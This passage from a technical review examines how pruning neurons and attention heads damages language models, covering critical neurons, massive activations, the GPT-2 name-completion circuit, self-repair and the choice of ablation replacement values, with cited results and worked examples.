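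The choice of prompts made little difference. Five separate sets of prompts, covering the same four kinds of task, gave groups that overlapped by 74% to 97% on average, depending on the model.

Ji and colleagues conclude that keystone neurons mostly form during pretraining, because pretrained models shared many of them with their instruction-trained versions. The Gemma 3 family was an exception, and many of its keystone neurons changed. However, the number of keystone neurons grew after instruction training from 30 to 90 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 151 to 6,400 in Mixtral-8x7B, so most of the keystone neurons in these two instruction-trained models were new. Qin and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They found three critical neurons in the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-72B, and masking the same three in the pretrained version raised its perplexity from 5.5 to more than 51,000. Neither study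 followed a model through pretraining to see when these neurons became critical.

### Super weights and massive activations

Researchers knew by 2024 that a few components of language models have outsized effects. Qin and colleagues describe work on "super weights" as showing that changing a single weight in a down matrix can do catastrophic damage. Such a weight connects one feed-forward neuron to one entry of the residual stream, so masking that entry's row in the matrix would also remove the weight.

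*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) reported that a very small number of activations can be 100,000 times larger than others. These values stay largely constant whatever the input, so they work like a bias, a fixed number added to the network's calculations. They also cause attention to concentrate on the tokens where they occur, often the first token. An attention head has to divide a total weight of 1 among the tokens, even when none of them is relevant. By putting this weight on a token that contributes little, the head can do almost nothing.

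The proposed explanation for the collapse is that a few units write these very large values and later layers rely on them. Queipo-de-Llano et al. (2026) argue in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that these values are central to how models process text. In their account, early layers mix information broadly between tokens, middle layers mix little and work on a compressed representation, and late layers refine the result. Without the large values, attention could spread to tokens that the later layers would normally ignore.

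The rescaling step before each layer can also make a pruned model collapse. This step divides the residual stream by its typical size, measured as the root mean square of its entries. Suppose the stream is (100, 1, 1, 1), which has a typical size of about 50. After rescaling, each small entry is 0.02. If pruning removes the large value, the typical size falls to 0.87 and each small entry becomes 1.15, or 58 times larger. The next layer then receives numbers far outside the range it was trained on.

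This could also explain why masking three of four critical neurons has so little effect. Suppose a stream of 2,048 entries has four values of 1,000, and all the others are of size 1. Removing three of the large values doubles the rescaled size of the small entries, while removing all four multiplies it by 44.

One of Qin and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They multiplied the outputs of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B by various factors:

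| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 (masked) | 3,850,230 |
| −1 (sign reversed) | 25.8 |

Reversing the sign of these values changes them more than masking does, but it did far less harm. This makes sense if the later layers depend mostly on the size of the values, since a reversed value has the same effect on the rescaling as the original.

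Two other results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Qin and colleagues report that masking changed the rescaling values by exactly zero in every layer. This seems implausible when the model's output has changed completely, and they may have recorded the rescaling step's fixed weights by mistake. Ji and colleagues replaced the activations of keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their average over an answer, and accuracy still fell to zero. This replacement should preserve a massive activation that never changes, but not one that occurs only at the first token of the prompt, because the average covers only the answer. Keystone neurons may also include ordinary neurons whose exact activations matter, so the two studies may not have found the same thing.

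### A pruning list with 90 errors

By Ji and colleagues' count, 20% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is about 249,000. If a pruning list of that size wrongly included the 90 keystone neurons, it would still be 99.96% correct, but removing the listed neurons would make the model useless. The mistake would barely change measures of a ranking's average quality, such as its correlation with a better ranking.

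Removing neurons at random is unlikely to reveal that a model depends on a few of them. Ji and colleagues removed 1,408 randomly selected neurons from this model with little effect. A selection of that size would contain, on average, 0.1 of the 90 critical neurons. Testing neurons one at a time can also miss this dependence, as it did with Llama-3.2-1B.

Ranking neurons by activity partly protects the critical ones, because many of them are very active. When Qin and colleagues masked the 1,000 most active neurons in each of three 70-billion-weight models, perplexity rose only modestly. At least one neuron in each critical group must therefore have ranked below the top 1,000. Rank 1,000 is still far from the bottom of the list, so light pruning by activity would probably spare that neuron.

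Perplexity can also fail to reflect the damage. With its keystone neurons masked, Qwen3-8B had a perplexity of 19.5, only slightly worse than the 17.2 it had after random masking, but it got no answers right on any of the four benchmarks. One likely reason is that a perplexity test supplies the correct preceding text at every step, while a model writing an answer has to continue from its own mistakes. Anyone pruning a model should therefore also read some answers it generates.

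### Necessary for everything

Masking the keystone neurons reduces accuracy on mathematics from 50% to zero, but it also reduces accuracy on exam questions, programming and Chinese word problems to zero. They shouldn't be called mathematics neurons, because masking them breaks the model generally. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the drop in mathematics accuracy about how the model does mathematics.

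Showing that neurons contribute to one task in particular requires a comparison with other tasks. Mathematics models collapsed when their 10% most task-selective neurons were removed, but their answers in conversation changed relatively little, which makes this result more informative about task-specific contributions. Tests that remove the highest-scoring neurons first and measure only perplexity don't make this comparison, so a scoring method could do well on them just by ranking a few generally necessary neurons at the top.

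Training these neurons doesn't show what they do either. Ji and colleagues trained only the keystone neurons of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics examples. The model's accuracy on school word problems rose from 29% to 50%, compared with 45% when they trained the whole model. But they didn't test training an equally small group of other neurons. Training the same keystone neurons on safety data also improved the model's ability to recognise unsafe requests.

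Selectivity scores, which compare a neuron's activity across tasks, ignore how active the neuron is overall. Removing enough of the least selective neurons will therefore remove some that every task needs. A safer method would first protect those neurons and then rank the rest by selectivity.

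## Pruning GPT-2 on a task whose mechanism is known

When pruning makes a model fail at a task, the drop in accuracy doesn't show which internal step broke. Researchers can look for the broken step if they already know how the original model does the task. They know this in some detail for one task in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 feed-forward neurons of the older, ungated kind. For a 2026 preprint, researchers pruned this model in twelve ways and then examined the known mechanism. One pruned version kept every attention head in the mechanism but usually gave the wrong answer.

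### Completing a sentence with the right name

The task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call it indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They measured success by subtracting the model's logit for "John" from its logit for "Mary". Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and a difference of $d$ makes "Mary" $e^d$ times as likely as "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average difference of 3.56, or a factor of about 35. It gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

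The researchers found a circuit of 26 attention heads that largely accounts for how GPT-2 performs this task. It detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it, and copies the other name.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record at each token which token came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred |
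| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the subject, John |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to a name and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to a name and lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over much of the copying if the name movers are missing |

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with an average, and the model kept 87% of the score difference. But they left all the feed-forward layers in place, and the model needs those for the task too. Replacing the output of every feed-forward layer except the first with averages changed the difference to −1.1, meaning that John scored higher. Replacing only the first layer's output had a similar effect.

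Another of their experiments shows how an intact head can produce a wrong answer. They ran the model on sentences in which the two people had swapped roles, saved the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, and inserted them into runs on the original sentences. The difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. The name movers still copied a name, but it was now John. The S-inhibition heads supply two kinds of information about the subject, its position and its identity. The difference was −0.99 when they reversed only the position and 1.77 when they reversed only the identity, so position matters more.

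### Two ways to measure a head's effect

GPT-2 calculates a token's score by comparing the final residual stream with a fixed vector for that token. Because the stream is a sum of everything the heads and feed-forward layers have written, the score difference is also a sum, with one term for each component. Direct logit attribution calculates these terms. If component $c$ writes the vector $v_c$, its contribution is

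$$\frac{v_c \cdot (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})}{s}$$

where the $w$ vectors belong to the two names and $s$ stands for the final rescaling of the stream. Suppose $w_{\text{Mary}} = (1, 0)$, $w_{\text{John}} = (0, 1)$ and $s = 1$. A head that writes (3, 1) then contributes 2 in favour of Mary, and a head that writes (1, 3) contributes −2.

This method leaves out indirect effects, such as the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers. It can also give credit to a head whose output later heads erase. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a head in a model with four layers. It seemed to favour "bottom" over "top" at the end of a sentence about a cupboard, but its measured contribution stayed the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text. Heads two layers later removed about 90% of what it wrote. Janiak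 and colleagues recommend combining the method with activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a changed sentence, for example one in which Paul gives the drink instead of John, and save one head's output.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, but replace that head's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how much the score difference falls.

A large fall means the answer depends on information from that head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the test detects only information that differs between the two sentences. A component that signals only that a name should come next would show no effect, because a name should come next in both sentences.

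They also distinguish this test from its reverse, which inserts an output from the original sentence into a run on the changed one. If an answer requires both head A and head B, corrupting either one spoils the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough, as can happen with backup heads, only the restoring test shows that they matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the same patches could look more or less important depending on whether researchers measured probabilities or score differences.

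### Twelve pruned versions

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small. They removed either the smallest ones, ranked across the whole model, or random ones, taken equally from every layer. They measured a head's size by the norm of its query weights, which help determine where it attends, and a neuron's size by the norm of its input weights. They did not retrain the pruned models.

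The unpruned model preferred the right name in 94.8% of their sentences, with an average score difference of 2.94. The pruned models gave these accuracies, with the average difference in brackets:

| Removed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest heads | 51.4% (0.20) | 45.7% (−0.20) | 47.9% (−0.11) |
| Random heads | 36.4% (−0.71) | 31.0% (−0.59) | 41.6% (−0.24) |
| Smallest neurons | 17.7% (−2.48) | 33.7% (−1.32) | 42.2% (−0.69) |
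| Random neurons | 35.6% (−0.90) | 38.2% (−0.50) | 47.9% (−0.04) |

Removing the smallest half of the heads eliminated the name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers, so their direct contributions fell to zero. Many of these late heads have small query weights, although the task depends on them. After the removal, accuracy was close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two names. The researchers call this failure "zeroing".

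The attention values confirm that these heads had stopped working. The removed heads gave the right name a weight of 0.067 (1/15) and the subject 0.133 (2/15). Equal attention to every token would give these values in a 15-token sentence where Mary appears once and John twice.

### Intact heads that copy the wrong name

Removing the smallest 30% of neurons, about 11,000 of 36,864, caused a different failure. All 26 heads kept their weights, but most of the groups that write to the output reversed their direct contributions:

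| Group | Original model | Smallest 30% of neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.58 | −1.10 |
| Negative name movers | −2.09 | +0.48 |
| Backup name movers | +0.43 | −0.51 |
| S-inhibition heads | +0.38 | +0.08 |

In the pruned model, two of the name movers still attended strongly to a name and copied it, but it was the wrong name. One gave John a weight of 0.65 and Mary, the correct name, only 0.05. The other gave them 0.60 and 0.12. In the original model, Wang and colleagues measured an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name.

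Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this inversion and attribute it to damage in the residual stream. In their explanation, the feed-forward neurons supply information about the names and their positions, and without it the name movers attend to the wrong name. Their patching results fit this account. In all twelve pruned models, the S-inhibition heads, which should steer the name movers away from John, lost more of their causal effect than any other group.

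However, the four groups in the table add up to only −1.05, less than half of the total difference of −2.48. The rest must come from other heads, the feed-forward layers or the original token vectors, but the preprint doesn't report how much each contributes. The researchers also write that the reversal of the negative name movers harms accuracy, but these heads' contribution of +0.48 favours Mary. They lower the score of the name they attend to, so they probably now attend mostly to John as well.

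The error became weaker with more pruning. The name movers' contribution shrank from −1.10 at 30% pruning to about −0.39 at 50% and −0.16 at 70%. Accuracy therefore rose from 17.7% to 42.2%, although the model was getting worse at almost everything else. To favour John consistently, the model has to distinguish the two names. Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that heavier pruning destroys so much information in the stream that the heads lose this ability, weakening both correct and incorrect signals.

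### Below chance without a special failure

Eleven of the twelve pruned models scored below 50%, including all those that had lost random neurons or random heads. A simple tendency to favour repeated or recent names may explain part of this. In every test sentence, the wrong name appears twice and is also the most recent name, so a damaged model with this tendency would choose it more often than not.

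Losing the S-inhibition heads alone probably isn't enough to push the pruned models toward John. When Wang and colleagues removed all four from their circuit, the score difference was 0.24, which means almost no preference between the two names. The experiments with feed-forward layers suggest that damage to those layers can push the models toward John.

Random head pruning may cause the same error in a different way. It can remove the early heads that detect the repeated name but leave some of the name movers, which then receive less information about which name to avoid. Removing the smallest heads is more likely to remove the name movers. This comparison depends heavily on which heads were randomly selected, and the study used only one random seed. When 30% of heads are pruned at random, all three name movers would survive in only about one selection in three.

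### Perplexity puts the models in the wrong order

The researchers measured perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. The original model's perplexity was 11.5.

| Removed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest heads | 23.4 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Random heads | 140.1 | 140.7 | 538 |
| Smallest neurons | 74.6 | 262 | 18,934 |
| Random neurons | 102.1 | 300 | 1,126 |

The model with the strongest preference for the wrong name had a perplexity of 74.6, while the one with 30% of its heads removed at random had 140.1. Judged by perplexity, the first model looks less damaged, although it did much worse on the name task. But both values are far above the original model's 11.5, so a comparison with the original would show that both models were badly damaged. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, gives a clearer example of damage that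 perplexity doesn't reveal, in which rounding Gemma-2-2B's weights to 7 bits improved perplexity but degraded 18.7% of the internal features studied.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also argue that accuracy hides inversion, but their results don't support this. An accuracy of 17.7% on a choice between two names obviously indicates systematic error. Checking only whether the circuit's heads are still present would miss the problem. Accuracy is misleading mainly for comparing pruning ratios, since the model with a perplexity of 18,934 scored higher than the one with 74.6.

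### Which neurons did the researchers remove?

The preprint contradicts itself about which neurons magnitude pruning removed. It describes the method as removing those with the smallest norms, but attributes inversion to the removal of those with the largest. That explanation fails if the code removed the smallest, and if it removed the largest, the experiment tested something quite different from ordinary magnitude pruning.

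Another possible explanation is that ranking neurons across the whole model removed too many from the early layers, as it would have done in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In layer 1, the error of a tool that reconstructs the stream's values in the original model rose to about 350 times its previous level after this pruning, but not after random neuron pruning. Damage to the first feed-forward layer alone can reverse the model's preference. The preprint doesn't report how many neurons each layer lost. Removing as many neurons from each layer as this pruning did, but choosing them at random, as Eswar and colleagues did with rows, would show whether the choice of neurons matters.

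Setting the neurons to zero, rather than to their averages as Wang and colleagues did with heads, may also have caused some of the damage. A pruner could add each removed neuron's average contribution to the constant that its layer already adds to the stream, which would require no extra computation when the model runs.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, show that GPT-2 can lose the information in far more than 30% of its neurons and still do the name task. Their method learned which parts the task needs and gave the other parts the values they have on a changed sentence, instead of setting them to zero. It excluded 76.4% of the heads and 73.6% of the feed-forward neurons, and accuracy was 95.8%. The comparison with the pruning study doesn't show what prevented the error, because Haider and colleagues both chose the neurons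 differently and replaced their values differently.

The pruning study covers one small model and doesn't include recovery finetuning, which might quickly repair the inverted version. GPT-2 models from other training runs may also respond differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) found that, by its criterion, three heads were enough for the name task in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, but two were enough in each of five models of the same design trained from different random starting points. The unpruned model's accuracy also depends on the test sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7% for GPT-2 small on another set, well below the 94.8% and 99.3% in the two main studies.

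### A task that relies on feed-forward layers

Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the same twelve models on a second task. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied this task in the original GPT-2 small in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32.

Hanna and colleagues found that attention heads bring the starting year to the end of the sentence, where the last four feed-forward layers raise the scores of later years. Removing a single neuron from the second-to-last layer usually had almost no effect, and no neuron compared the years alone. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of the comparison.

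The unpruned model chose a valid year 94.0% of the time. After pruning, the accuracies were:

| Removed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest heads | 66.1% | 53.5% | 17.7% |
| Random heads | 49.9% | 1.0% | 8.2% |
| Smallest neurons | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random neurons | 33.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Neuron pruning did the most damage, as one would expect if feed-forward layers make the comparison. Scores near zero don't necessarily mean the comparison has reversed, because a model that always answered "01" would also be wrong every time.

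Equal pruning ratios also exaggerate the difference between heads and neurons. GPT-2's feed-forward layers have twice as many weights as its attention layers, so removing 30% of the neurons removes twice as many weights as removing 30% of the heads. A fairer comparison is between removing the smallest 30% of neurons, about 17 million weights, and the smallest 70% of heads, about 20 million. Pruning neurons still did more harm on both tasks. Accuracy on names was 17.7% after pruning neurons and 47.9% after pruning heads, and accuracy on years was 0.2% and 17.7%, respectively.

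The results for individual heads on the second task are less reliable. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute a circuit of six heads to Hanna and colleagues, who identified only two of those heads. Two of the other four are the negative name movers from the name task.

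## How other components compensate for a removed one

Removing one part of a network changes the inputs to later parts, and their outputs can then change in ways that partly offset the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It can make an important part look unimportant, because an ablation measures only the loss that remains after the later parts have compensated.

Suppose a core neuron adds 4 to the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's score. A later neuron contributes −1, so the margin is 3. Removing the core neuron changes the later neuron's input, and the later neuron now contributes +1. The margin falls by only 2, to 1, even though the core neuron contributed 4.

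When each neuron is tested alone, the core neuron scores 2 and the opposing neuron scores −1, because removing the opposing neuron raises the margin from 3 to 4. The opposing neuron therefore looks harmful, but without the core neuron, only the opposing neuron keeps the margin positive. Removing both lowers the margin by 3, three times the sum of their scores. A passive duplicate can also hide a neuron's importance, but the opposing neuron differs from a duplicate in that its output changes when the other neuron is removed.

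### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

An early example came from the name task in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over much of the copying when the name movers are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues repeated the measurement in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) and found that ablating the three name movers lowered the average score difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the score difference fell by another 0.57.

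McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. They compared how much the layer directly raised the score of the model's preferred next token with how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output.

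The researchers expected the preferred token's score to fall by at least the replaced layer's direct contribution, because replacing a layer can also disrupt later ones. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less. One reason was that a later attention layer contributed more than before. In one example, layer 20 took over part of the work of layer 18. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. The other reason was that late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score at the middle layers, where they were strongest.

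Wang and colleagues, who discovered backup heads, suspected that dropout caused them. But self-repair also occurs in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes damages parts of a network, which would also favour backups, but they did not test this.

### Single heads on ordinary text

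Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, made smaller changes and used more varied text. They ablated one attention head at a time in several model families, mostly on a million tokens from the Pile, and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's score, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

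Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score even rose after the ablation. The researchers give no overall percentage recovered because the fractions for single tokens take extreme values.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, the rescaling of the residual stream by its size, and needs no response from any head or neuron. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the final rescaling leaves everything else slightly larger. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$ and no other part responds, the score changes by

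$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head directly adds 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in the divisor reduces the drop in the score from 0.5 to 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They call the number a rough indication, and elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. How often the divisor shrinks also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, ablation shrank the divisor on 91% of tokens with resampled values, 99% with averages, and 100% with zeros.

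A few neurons account for another part of the repair. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of the head they tested, but which neuron did this varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

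### Less repair in larger models

In the preprint *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured several of these effects together on the name task. They ablated the heads that copy the right name and divided the resulting repair into three parts. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict lowered it less, which restored 0.32 of the score difference. All the other heads and feed-forward layers restored 0.51, and normalisation restored about 0.14.

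They then did similar direct damage to six Pythia models, all trained on the same text. In one condition, they held the heads most responsible for the repair at their original outputs. A negative loss means the score difference ended up above its original value.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Actual loss | Loss with the responding heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
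| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models repaired all the damage, while the three larger ones repaired about a third to a half. The last column shows that individual heads in the larger models still respond in helpful ways. One reason for the difference is that the smaller models have more suppression that can weaken when a component is removed. In the intact Pythia-410M, the suppressing heads lower the score difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in Pythia-12B.

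A pruning method that looks harmless on a small model may therefore do more damage to a large one. However, Siam and colleagues found that their larger mathematics and programming models tolerated the loss of neurons better than the smaller ones. Self-repair is only one factor in how much pruning a model can tolerate, and Gupta and colleagues tested a single task.

### Removing a signal by degrees

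An ordinary ablation compares a network with and without a component, so it can't show whether another component switches on when the first one fails or was responding to it all along. To find out, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu varied the strength of the first component's signal in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Lexsi Labs preprint, October 2026).

The researchers asked four models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. The margin was the average score of words such as "True" minus the average score of words such as "False", or the reverse when the statement was false. In each model they found one or two feed-forward neurons, which they call the core, with a large influence on the answer. When they gave the core the activations it has on the partner statement, the margin, added up over both statements in a pair, shrank by more than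 half:

| Model | Core neurons | Original margin | Margin after the swap | Core's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

These percentages overstate what the core contributes, because the swap makes its signal point to the wrong answer. If the margin changes linearly with the signal, a neutral signal would reduce the margin by a little over a quarter, about half as much as the swap does.

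The researchers describe the strength of the core's signal by a dose, $\lambda$. If $a$ is a core neuron's activation on a statement, $m$ is the midpoint between its activations on that statement and its partner, and $v$ is the value that an experimenter puts in, then

$$\lambda = \frac{v-m}{a-m}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about whether the statement is true, and −1 is the full swap. To measure what a later neuron contributes at a given dose, they held the core at that dose, gave the later neuron the activation it has on the partner statement, and recorded how much the margin fell. Their proposed law is that this contribution changes in a straight line:

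$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

"Own" is what the neuron contributes when the core's signal is neutral, and $\gamma$ is its response to the core. In the opening example, the opposing neuron contributes −1 at a dose of 1 and +1 at a dose of 0, so its own contribution is 1 and $\gamma$ is −2. If the core neuron contributes 4 times the dose, the law gives:

| Dose | Core neuron | Opposing neuron | Margin |
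|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −4 | 3 | −1 |

A backup that switched on only when the core failed would stay flat at first and then rise.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that the core can influence. Many are feed-forward neurons, and the others are single outputs of attention heads or combinations of outputs calculated from the weights. For 68 of the directions, $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52, which they call counterweights, and positive for 16, which they call relays because these pass on the core's signal.

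To test whether the response is a straight line, the researchers fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the direction's range. This is better evidence than a nonzero slope, which doesn't by itself show linearity, but they note that other smooth curves might fit as well. The law also requires separate "own" values for true and false statements, and it fails at doses beyond −1, where the responses level off.

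Most counterweights change less than the neuron in the example. One in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct contributed −2.86 on true statements in the intact model and −0.50 after the full swap, so it still opposed the correct answer, but less strongly. It supported the correct answer only at a dose of −3, far outside the core's normal range.

### Standing opposition and the earlier view

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, the counterweights always oppose the core, and ablating the core removes that opposition. They don't think the network recruits a backup when the core fails. Two other results support this view. A direction's response tended to be larger when its input weights more closely matched the core's output vector, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models, so the connection exists before any ablation. And in GPT-2 small, seven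 of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the law, all with negative slopes.

A head can have a negative slope without opposing the answer if it already helps a little and helps more as the core's signal weakens. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, whose combined direct contribution grew from 0.57 to 1.68, could fit this description. The law casts doubt on the idea of a dormant backup that switches on suddenly, but it doesn't show that every compensating part was working against the answer beforehand.

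The counterweights also explain only a small part of the loss. In three of the four models, the main ones restored 6% to 11% of the margin lost to the intervention. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses examined, much less than Rushing and Nanda's results would suggest, possibly because swapping in a realistic activation changes the size of the residual stream less than removing a head does.

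The two studies also differed in scope. Ahmad and colleagues averaged over pairs of similar statements in one task and measured a single word of the answer. They chose their directions by looking for outputs that promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other neurons. Rushing and Nanda used many kinds of text and found that different neurons contributed in different places. Some of that variation might come from uncontrolled doses, as the dose account implies, but testing this would require varying the dose on ordinary text. Until someone does, the law is better evidence about how certain neurons respond than about why self-repair happens in general.

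### What to put in place of a removed part

The dose also helps explain why different kinds of ablation disagree. Suppose the core neuron in the example has an activation of 5 on true statements and 1 on false ones, with a midpoint of 3. If the straight line continued a little beyond −1, these replacement values would have the following effects on a true statement:

| Replacement | Value | Dose | Margin | Apparent importance |
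|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 | −2 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Value from another true statement | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Value from a false statement | 1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

Setting this neuron's activation to zero acts as strong evidence that the statement is false, because the rest of the network has adapted to activations between 1 and 5, where lower values indicate falsehood more strongly. On a false statement, replacing the activation with zero would raise the margin from 3 to 4, making the neuron look harmful.

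In Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, the researchers distinguish deletion, which removes information, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. If $M_A(X,a)$ is the model's output on input $X$ with part $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its difference from the original output $M(X)$, the optimal constant is

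$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Gradient descent adjusts the replacement value, starting from the average, to minimize the damage. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, so any extra damage from zeros, averages or resampled values comes from spoofing.

The value that replaces a removed component can add a lot of damage. On the name task in GPT-2 small, for the median attention head or feed-forward layer, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampled values, and 33% as much as averages. The replacement value also changed which components looked important. The rank correlation with a ranking based on inserting values from a sentence with different names was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for averages and resampled values, and 0.59 for zeros.

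Differences between constants were smaller when Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), replaced many units at once. Their units were entries of the vectors that attention heads compute, chosen at random. Besides zeros, averages and resampled values, they tried each unit's most common activation, which they call its peak. With half of the units replaced, accuracy in per cent was:

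| Replacement | OPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B | RoBERTa-large | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Average | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled, best version | 29.9 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Most of these units have activations centred on zero, so zero, the average and the peak are often nearly equal. Feed-forward neurons may behave differently. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels, so they are a harsher test than values from ordinary inputs. The ranking also changed with heavier pruning. With 90% of the units replaced, RoBERTa's accuracy was 11.2% using zeros and 6.4% using peaks.

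Replacing a component's output with zero measures the damage from deleting the component outright, as most pruning does. Replacing it with its average measures what the network loses when the output no longer varies with the input. Replacing it with a resampled value tests how the network handles information about the wrong input, which is useful for tracing information but doesn't correspond to any pruned model. Optimal ablation measures the least damage possible with a constant output.

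If a pruned layer keeps a removed neuron's average contribution, the importance score should measure the effect of replacing the neuron's output with its average. Scoring neurons this way and then deleting them outright would underestimate the damage for neurons like the one in the example.

### Rescoring during pruning

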